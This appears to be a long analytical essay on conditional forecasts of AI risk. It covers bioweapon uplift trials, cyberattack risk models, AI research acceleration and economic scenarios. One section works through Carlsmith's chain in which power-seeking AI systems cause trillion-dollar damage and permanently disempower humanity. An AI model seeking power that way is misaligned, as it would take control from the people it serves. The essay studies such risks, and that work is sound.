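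Evidence wouldn't reduce the disagreement much if everyone interpreted it in the same way. Suppose the trial persuades every respondent to halve their forecast. A forecast of 1% falls to 0.5%, and a forecast of 0.005% falls to 0.0025%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the first respondent still thinks an outbreak is 200 times as likely as the second does.

The result could bring people's risk forecasts closer together if they had disagreed about the risk mainly because they disagreed about beginners' ability. Those who had expected beginners to do well would lower their forecasts a lot, and those who had expected them to fail would leave theirs unchanged. METR describes beginners' ability as a major point of disagreement before the trial, which supports this explanation. But the institute found only small differences in forecasts of outbreak risk between people who had forecast the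 trial well and people who had forecast it badly. That suggests most of the disagreement about risk had other sources, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Seeing the group's answers can move both high and low forecasts toward the middle. A respondent at 5% who learns that most people are below 1% has a reason to lower their forecast even if the trial taught them nothing. This can be sensible, since the middle of a group is often more accurate than a typical member, but the group's answers aren't new information about biology. To separate this effect from the trial's, the institute could have collected one forecast after showing the trial's result and another after showing the group's answers. The 12 people who didn't return may also have had unusually high or low forecasts, in which case their absence would narrow the range.

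The respondents also closely agreed about the next trial. The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one success in a group of 77. For a trial in 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half from 8% to 15%. A success rate of 25%, the condition for the 0.7% risk forecast, would therefore surprise most of them, even in 2030. It would be less surprising to someone who remembers how early AI passed the virology test, and the Forecasting Research Institute points out that AI's test scores have outpaced most forecasts. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, which may test both the forecasts of success and the risk forecasts that depend on them.

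### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

AI had already matched the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test when these respondents gave their first forecasts. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study had predicted that the 2028 risk would be 1.5% if this happened. The new group put it at 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. At least three-quarters of the new group gave 1% or less, so a small chance shift in the median can't explain the gap.

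The change in who answered explains part of the difference. The 1.5% came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up 39% of the new sample. Superforecasters in the earlier study had put the risk at only 0.7% if AI reached the milestone, so the mixed group's forecast should be compared with a figure between 0.7% and 1.5%. The new respondents' other answers don't suggest that they were more skeptical in general. They put the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core tasks. The earlier experts had given 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which is probably harder. The two groups seem to have had similar views about how much practical success would matter.

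A difference in how the two surveys defined the outcome can't explain the lower forecast. Both seem to have used the same thresholds. If the earlier survey counted only deaths, the newer definition was broader and should have led to a higher forecast.

AI companies had strengthened their safeguards by the time of the new survey, which could have lowered the risk. But the safeguards would have had to cancel the whole increase in risk, and the earlier experts didn't expect even a much stronger set of measures to do that.

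Some respondents may not have known about the milestone. The institute had published the finding in July 2025 and TIME had reported it, so many of the biosecurity experts had probably heard, but a superforecaster who follows other subjects, such as elections, might not have. People who hadn't heard can't be blamed for not updating. One more question, asking whether AI had yet matched expert virologists on the test, would have identified them.

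Others may have known about the test and thought it unimportant. Epoch AI argues that such tests may miss physical bottlenecks, which are a main reason for doubting that language models make bioweapons much easier to build. But the median respondent expected AI to more than double beginners' success in a real laboratory, and still put the risk at 0.3%.

The gap is more likely to come from a difference in how people thought about the two surveys' questions than from experts breaking their word, as many of Tetlock's did. Unless some people took part in both studies, nobody in the new sample had said they would move to 1.5%. People can answer a baseline question from a general sense of how rare such disasters are, which a year of AI progress may hardly change. To answer a conditional question, they have to consider how much one alarming capability changes the risk. If the new group's forecasts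 for future trials come from the first round, the same difference would explain why they fit poorly with the group's own baseline. This explanation is a guess, and much of the gap could instead be due to respondents not knowing about the milestone.

The trial can't explain the 0.3%, because respondents gave that figure before they knew the result. But it does show how far someone who had moved to 1.5% could reasonably have come back down. Take the invented respondent from the previous section, who gave a 60% chance that passing the virology test meant real practical help for attackers (a 2.3% risk) and a 40% chance that it didn't (0.3%). Nine people succeeded in the trial, and four of them had AI. About half of the nine should have had AI if it made no difference, and about three-quarters if it tripled people's chances. Four out of nine is about six and a half times as likely if AI made no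 difference as if it tripled people's chances.

If real practical help means a tripling, the respondent's 60% therefore falls to about 19%, and their forecast of an outbreak falls from 1.5% to 0.7%. If it means only a doubling, the trial is weaker evidence, and the outbreak forecast falls to about 1.1%. Both outbreak forecasts fall too far if the main danger is AI helping people who already have laboratory training, because the trial didn't study them. Someone who held the earlier experts' view would need reasons beyond this trial to reach 0.2%.

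The cleanest check is still to survey the original experts again. The institute should first ask for their current baseline without mentioning the test, then ask again after reminding them of the result and their earlier answers. If the baseline jumps only after the reminder, the original survey measured what experts think when asked about a warning sign, rather than what they think when it arrives.

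## Models that split a conditional risk into steps

Someone who forecasts the risk of an epidemic if AI passes a test has to judge several things at once, such as who would misuse the AI, whether they would succeed and how far the disease would spread. The published forecast is a single number that doesn't show these judgments. Some researchers instead ask forecasters about each step toward the harm and multiply the answers.

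Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the danger that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith considers AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. The argument has six steps, and each probability supposes that all the earlier steps are true:

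| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Risk of catastrophe if the steps up to here are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 10% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than flawed versions that still look attractive | 40% | 25% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
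| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The last column uses the same numbers to give a series of conditional forecasts. Reaching the first step, which is a milestone, would raise Carlsmith's forecast only from 5% to 8%. Learning that the third step was true would raise it more, from 10% to 25%.

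Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. The total was about 0.1% with low values for every step and about 40% with high values, and Carlsmith's central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending partly on mood. The chain also leaves out some routes to the same catastrophe, such as AI that people deploy by accident, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new values for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

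### What the superforecasters made of the same steps

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities. They put the overall risk at 1%, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their estimates were well below Carlsmith's on each of the last three steps, at 25% for the trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

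Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree more than their totals of 5% and 1% suggest. If AI systems do seek power and cause $1 trillion of damage, Carlsmith's last two steps imply a 38% risk of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 2%.

However, the superforecasters' figures are not quite consistent. Their last three values multiply to 0.5%, so the total could not reach 1% even if the first three steps were certain. This is probably because each figure summarizes a different set of answers, as with the medians of the three invented forecasters in the first section.

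Part of the gap may also come from different interpretations of the terms. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future the AI systems would create and on what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith says the steps are not precise enough for a prediction market. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for the last step, their total would have been about 2.4%.

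Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk more directly. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together, these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than twice the total from the chain. But the direct question covered another 130 years and didn't require the catastrophe to follow the six steps, so the difference doesn't show that splitting the question lowered the estimate. Carlsmith has moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view.

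### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of such chains argue that they can make almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so no more than a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

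Trump's success surprised many people, so a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. Arbital places the error in the later stages. Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, instead of a candidate who had already won everything up to that point. If he had given the last two stages a combined 75%, his forecast would have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%.

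Silver knew that each probability should be conditional on the earlier stages. But it is hard to fully assume that those stages have happened, as it was for the students whom Zhao and colleagues asked to assume an election result.

An invented example shows how this error grows. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step therefore has a 50% chance. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, and the remaining steps become much more likely:

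| How far the person supposes the earlier steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Halfway | 50% | 66% | 70% | 70% | 16% |
| Fully | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 33% |

Someone who moves only halfway ends up with half the correct risk, even though each of their answers is off by at most 20 percentage points. Carlsmith's total is about as sensitive, since adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle steps raises it from 5% to 10%.

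Arbital adds that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so a motivated skeptic can lower the overall probability just by listing more stages. Some of the listed stages may also be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had made the sixth stage. Yudkowsky, who won the Olympiad bet against Christiano, calls the method doomed and says he has never used it.

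The arithmetic is sound, since the probability that several things all happen equals the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps. Carlsmith discussed the fallacy in the original report and replied that a forecast with few steps can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen. People often find a detailed story more believable than they should, and splitting it into steps can help correct for that. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

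As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product was again about 5%. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-step version and tried to keep the numbers consistent.

One of the report's other reviewers provides better evidence that splitting a risk into steps doesn't force a low answer. This reviewer used three broad steps and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment is well below a cautious, middling probability, so reluctance to give extreme answers can't explain their low total. They might still have reached a low total because they didn't assume that the earlier steps had happened.

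The bias can also work in the other direction. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe and gives each an 80% chance, safety has only a 26% chance. A person worried about AI could lower that figure by adding to the list, just as a skeptic could lower the chance of catastrophe by adding steps toward it. Silver's forecast is a single case, which critics remember because Trump won. To find out whether chained estimates are usually too low, someone would have to collect many of them and compare the totals with what happened.

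### A bioterrorism model with six inputs

Righetti applies the same method to epidemics caused by lone attackers. An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths within three years. The milestone has two parts. A trial must find that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and AI must also help people produce attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory. Righetti multiplies six inputs, rates the evidence for each and changes two of them when AI reaches the milestone:

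| Input | Evidence available | Changes with the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with the education and money | High | No |
| Laboratory success rate | Low | Yes |
| Operational success rate | Medium | No |
| Share of people who would try in a given year | Low | Yes |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Low | No |
| Deaths if it does | High | No |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The yearly risks of an epidemic, with 90% ranges in brackets, were:

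| | Without the milestone | With the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti's expected death toll rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the reviewers' from 2,000 to 8,000. Both sets of estimates imply that the milestone multiplies the risk of an epidemic by six or seven. But the ranges are so wide that the low end of each with the milestone is far below the high end without it.

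In Righetti's model, the milestone raises the number of people who could carry out an attack elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the added people are not specialists and Righetti thinks non-specialists are less likely to try. Righetti leaves the chance of operational success unchanged, even though half of the milestone concerns planning. A reader who disagrees can change that value in a calculator Righetti published, which isn't possible with the direct forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

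The evidence is weak for both inputs that the milestone changes. Active Site's trial has since improved the evidence on laboratory success. At the top of its confidence interval, about 17% of beginners would succeed with AI, so a ten-point rise is unlikely but not quite ruled out. Trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, and past attempts are too rare to show how AI would change that number.

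The reviewers' similar answers are less reassuring than they look, because the reviewers were assessing Righetti's analysis and could have started from its numbers. The model and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey share an author, and they are even less independent because Righetti drew on answers from the survey when choosing the model's inputs.

### From hacking tests to the cost of cyberattacks

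Righetti's milestone is a result from a trial with people, which takes months to run. Companies can test a model on a standard set of problems much faster, so researchers at SaferAI tried to connect scores on such tests to risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) begins with the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company succeeds at one step, creating and deploying malicious software.

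The experts first learned that professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. They then looked at five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which lists the fastest human team's time for each puzzle. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five puzzles. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had an AI that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They put it at 30% to 35% for the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

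The workshop was small, and experts had only 15 minutes per task, including discussion. Some felt pressure to raise their answer each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. By the fourth task, the published answers come from only five people. Three in one discussion group gave 55% to 60%, and the two in the other group both gave 33%, so the average of 48% falls between the two groups' answers.

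The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. One thought that AI able to solve them would greatly help low-skilled criminals. The other thought a high score would mean little, because real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles. Experts had the same uncertainty about the virology test. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that measure how much AI helps people.

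A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of attack from start to finish. Its inputs are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts judge each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that AI can solve problems up to a given difficulty.

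Nine experts estimated the inputs for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. The scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, each with a range, and revised them after a discussion. The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

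With the AI systems of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. For those two, the simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might hinder the attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very costly outcomes that raise an average. The fall may therefore come more from how they expressed uncertainty than from any effect they expected AI to have.

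In the ransomware scenario, where human experts also gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would multiply the total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Such gaps can easily arise when estimates are multiplied, since if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower.

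Asking for many separate answers also exposes mistakes that a single forecast would hide. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes rated AI as less dangerous when it could solve a harder problem, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

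### Asking for the parts or the whole

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that this work produces better forecasts than describing an AI model to experts and asking how much damage it will do. Someone who forecasts the total can account for profitable attacks attracting more attackers, or heavy losses pushing companies and governments to improve their defenses. SaferAI's models hold defenses fixed and treat the inputs as independent.

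That assumption can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 successful attacks, and the cost per attack will be either $1 million or $3 million, with equal chances in each case. If the number and the cost are independent, the expected damage is $400 million. If the higher number always comes with the higher cost, it is $500 million. If more attacks lead to better defenses, so that the higher number always comes with the lower cost, it is $300 million.

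Dependence between inputs has a larger effect on the range. Suppose a model multiplies six inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 15. If one mistaken belief about AI shifts all six the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of 729. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing all the inputs for each simulated outcome from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. This captures disagreements between experts, but not links between the errors within a single expert's ranges.

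SaferAI replied to the commenter that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who forecast a total may be picturing different attacks. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the answers, but acknowledged that these results might not apply to its models and that it hadn't compared the two methods itself. The commenter objected that easy agreement on the parts is no advantage if experts disagree about the total, because they must then disagree about how the parts combine, which the researchers have decided for them.

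Splitting the risk into steps makes it easier to find which part is wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts ten times the usual damage and real losses don't change, researchers can review the model. They also warn that there is still little data on harm demonstrably caused by AI, and SaferAI has not yet tested its cyber models against real incidents. Even if the value for every step were accurate, the total could still be wrong if the model left out an important response, such as better defenses.

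A later cyber model, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), used both methods to study programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. The main obstacle to making them is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets an attacker take control without the victim doing anything. The milestone was a study showing that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to exploit such a flaw within three months.

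Halstead and Righetti's step-by-step model multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness and the potential damage, and implied that the milestone would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage from the first major worm. In direct forecasts, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had between 17 and 21 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters. The median expert expected AI to reach the milestone in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can exploit software flaws.

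The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about some of the inputs, including how willing governments would be to release such a worm. Their differences may have cancelled out by chance. Or they may have started from a total that seemed reasonable, since all of them had read an early version of the report before answering. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning some experts to forecast the parts and others the total, before showing anyone an estimate. If the forecasts were about outcomes that resolve within a year, such as losses from ransomware, researchers could also see which method was more accurate.

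## Forecasts of faster AI progress given test results

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast whether AI would become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether this faster progress would have extreme effects on society. They answered both questions with and without assuming that various milestones had been reached. METR calls the study a pilot and warns that its results are only suggestive. All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had done machine learning research or had an advanced degree in a relevant field, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

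### What a threefold acceleration means

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, or compute, and partly because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Effective compute combines the two. If a new model is trained with twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

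Respondents forecast whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months.

Because growth compounds, this is more demanding than it may sound. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over six years. To do the same in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. If the old tenfold growth was a fourfold increase in compute multiplied by a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms, and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve 250-fold a year. That is about six times their old pace once compounding is taken into account. Respondents thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a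 model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

### Month-long projects and day-long tests

Respondents then made forecasts assuming that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' more than doubled, to 18%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

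One respondent's published rationale may explain why the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The respondent wrote that novelty and open-ended planning seemed important for speeding up AI research, and that shorter tests didn't measure them well. Success at month-long projects would show that AI had the skills this person thought were missing.

It is harder to say why the experts hardly changed their forecasts. They may have thought the milestone was almost irrelevant to acceleration. An expert who held both median forecasts and gave the milestone an 80% chance would put the chance of acceleration at 18% even if AI did not reach it. Or they may have thought the milestone mattered much more but been nearly certain that AI would reach it. If the same expert gave the milestone a 97% chance, the implied chance of acceleration without it would fall to about 4%. The median may also hide large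 changes by individuals, since it comes from only eight answers.

The deadline may also have lowered the forecasts. If AI first managed month-long projects at the end of 2026, two years would remain. If the speed-up then took a year to arrive, five years of progress at the old pace would have to happen in 2028. A respondent could therefore expect AI systems that do research to transform the field eventually and still give a low forecast.

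A milestone based on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning engineering problems that take human experts about a day, did not change either group's forecasts much. Many respondents already expected AI to exceed human performance on RE-Bench by 2027. One called a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores, "very likely to happen", so their baseline forecast already accounted for nearly all of what they could learn from it. Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench?* (2025) gave a median date of March 2027 from 13 forecasters for a slightly higher score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median RE-Bench forecast for 2025 was basically right.

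Another respondent gave the RE-Bench score at least a 50% chance but doubted what it would mean. The benchmark has a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers might train their models to do well on it, even unintentionally, without making them better at research. This is a reason not to update even for someone who would be surprised to see AI reach the score.

### A panel says AI can replace researchers

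The groups disagreed more when they supposed that an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the pilot thought AI progress was more likely than not to accelerate threefold, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

The case for a large update is that AI that can replace one researcher could replace a great many. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies currently employ. This assumes that expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's models.

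Even if the panel's verdict is right, progress might not triple. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute that extra researchers don't supply, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues discuss a measure of whether growth in AI research labor would outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements. After full automation, progress speeds up if the measure is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them include values below 1. The estimates also assume that compute and data don't become bottlenecks.

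Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to doing the work autonomously, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. How much progress a panel expects from automation could therefore depend on where its members work, even if they all agree that AI can do the job.

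Others might doubt the verdict itself because it is a judgment, not a test result. Anthropic based a risk report partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Later that year, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since being faster at one's own tasks doesn't speed up everything else. But a panel that relied on impressions of productivity could declare researchers replaceable well before progress had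 tripled.

### From acceleration to extreme events

For the second link, respondents estimated the probability of four extreme events that METR chose as rough signs of transformation. An unprecedented rise in global energy use, such as a doubling in one year, would indicate extremely rapid growth, while a halving of energy use or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would indicate instability. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%.

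Both groups gave much higher forecasts when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The rises were similar in relative terms, yet the gap stayed open. These invented forecasters show how that can happen. Each triples their risk forecast if progress accelerates, and their chances of acceleration are the pilot's medians:

| | Superforecaster | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceleration | 8% | 20% |
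| Baseline risk | 0.4% | 20% |
| Risk if progress accelerates | 1.2% | 60% |
| Implied risk if it doesn't | 0.33% | 10% |

The expert's forecast is 50 times the superforecaster's both before and after the update, but the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 59. Learning whether progress accelerates can't settle their disagreement, because even if it never speeds up, the expert's forecast is still 30 times the superforecaster's, as the last row shows. Most of their disagreement is about how AI would affect the world, however fast it progresses.

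The two forecasts rise by the same ratio, but by Bayes' rule, the expert treats acceleration as about twice as strong evidence as the superforecaster does. The superforecaster's odds roughly triple, while the expert's rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. Comparing ratios of probabilities is even less useful for people with high baselines, since a forecast of 20% can't rise more than fivefold.

### What respondents took acceleration to mean

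The comparison is also doubtful because respondents had different ideas of what a threefold acceleration would lead to. Experts generally thought it implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much or cause a COVID-level disaster, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would likely intervene.

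When forecasting what would happen if AI progress accelerated, experts may therefore be assuming AGI, while superforecasters may mostly be assuming better versions of familiar software. If so, the similar ratios could be a coincidence.

How much of the gap this could explain depends on the individual. If the superforecaster in the table thinks an acceleration has a 50% chance of involving AGI, their risk given AGI is at most 2.4%, even if all of their 1.2% risk comes from cases with AGI. That is far below the expert's 60%. But if they give AGI only a 5% chance, their risk given AGI could be as high as 24%, and the two might disagree mainly about what the condition meant. Asking forecasters how likely AGI is if progress accelerates, and how likely the event is if both happen, would distinguish these cases.

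The near-agreement about the first link (18% and 20.5%) may be less solid for the same reason, since the forecasts may be for somewhat different events. METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted its definitions differently, despite its efforts to make them precise. Effective compute depends on how much more compute developers would have needed to match a new model with old algorithms, which nobody can test directly over large gaps. No single benchmark covers models of such different ability, so the definition relies on an imagined panel that judges their relative economic value.

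### Where the milestones stand in late 2026

AI progress has made RE-Bench much less useful for comparing the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which counts each attempt as a pass or a failure, lists a success rate of 97% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from 62% for Opus 4.5. A pass differs from the 1.4 score in the pilot, so these figures don't formally establish whether that milestone was reached. METR's broader collection of tasks was also nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

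AI does not yet seem able to reach the month-long milestone, which the superforecasters found informative. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker when a task requires strategic judgment. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do tasks that take several months by mid-2028, based on task length doubling about every three months. If "several" means four, the same trend reaches one month around the end of 2027, roughly a year too late to meet the pilot's condition.

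Such a milestone is also expensive to check. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. A month-long version, at about 160 hours per task, would take five times as much work, not counting task design.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, comes closest to measuring the acceleration itself. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But people still directed the research, so the report doesn't show that AI can replace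 them. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

The doubling may be closer to the pilot's threefold acceleration than it looks, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the pilot's baseline ended before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures had already sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If that earlier speed-up was 1.5-fold, Anthropic's pace would now be nearly three times the pre-2024 rate.

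However, benchmark points don't translate directly into effective compute, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company. The pilot also requires six years' worth of progress within two years, so if the first year brought two years' worth, the second would have to bring four.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute don't appear to have repeated or enlarged the pilot, but in late 2025 the institute asked its larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI research. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than predicted. The test is small, though, and the model got that score by solving five of just 15 problems.

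The panel also shows how some forecasters' views have changed since the pilot. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast of AI's importance by 2040 about nine months after first making it. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. Superforecasters had also moved in the pilot when they supposed that AI could do month-long projects. The two groups could converge on this scale and still disagree widely about the pilot's extreme events, because AI could become as important as electricity without causing a disaster.

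## Economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The experts and superforecasters in the acceleration pilot disagreed mostly about what faster AI progress would do to the world. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a similar question about the economy in larger surveys. Forecasts in these surveys are conditional on a scenario for 2030, with advances in science, software, art and robotics, instead of on one test result.

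The scenarios come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The respondents are experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. That wave covered science and medicine, including the Millennium problem forecast. Later waves covered AI research, robotics, the economy and security.

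### Three versions of 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used LEAP's scenarios in a separate survey of economists and other groups. These are some of the abilities in each scenario:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
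| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

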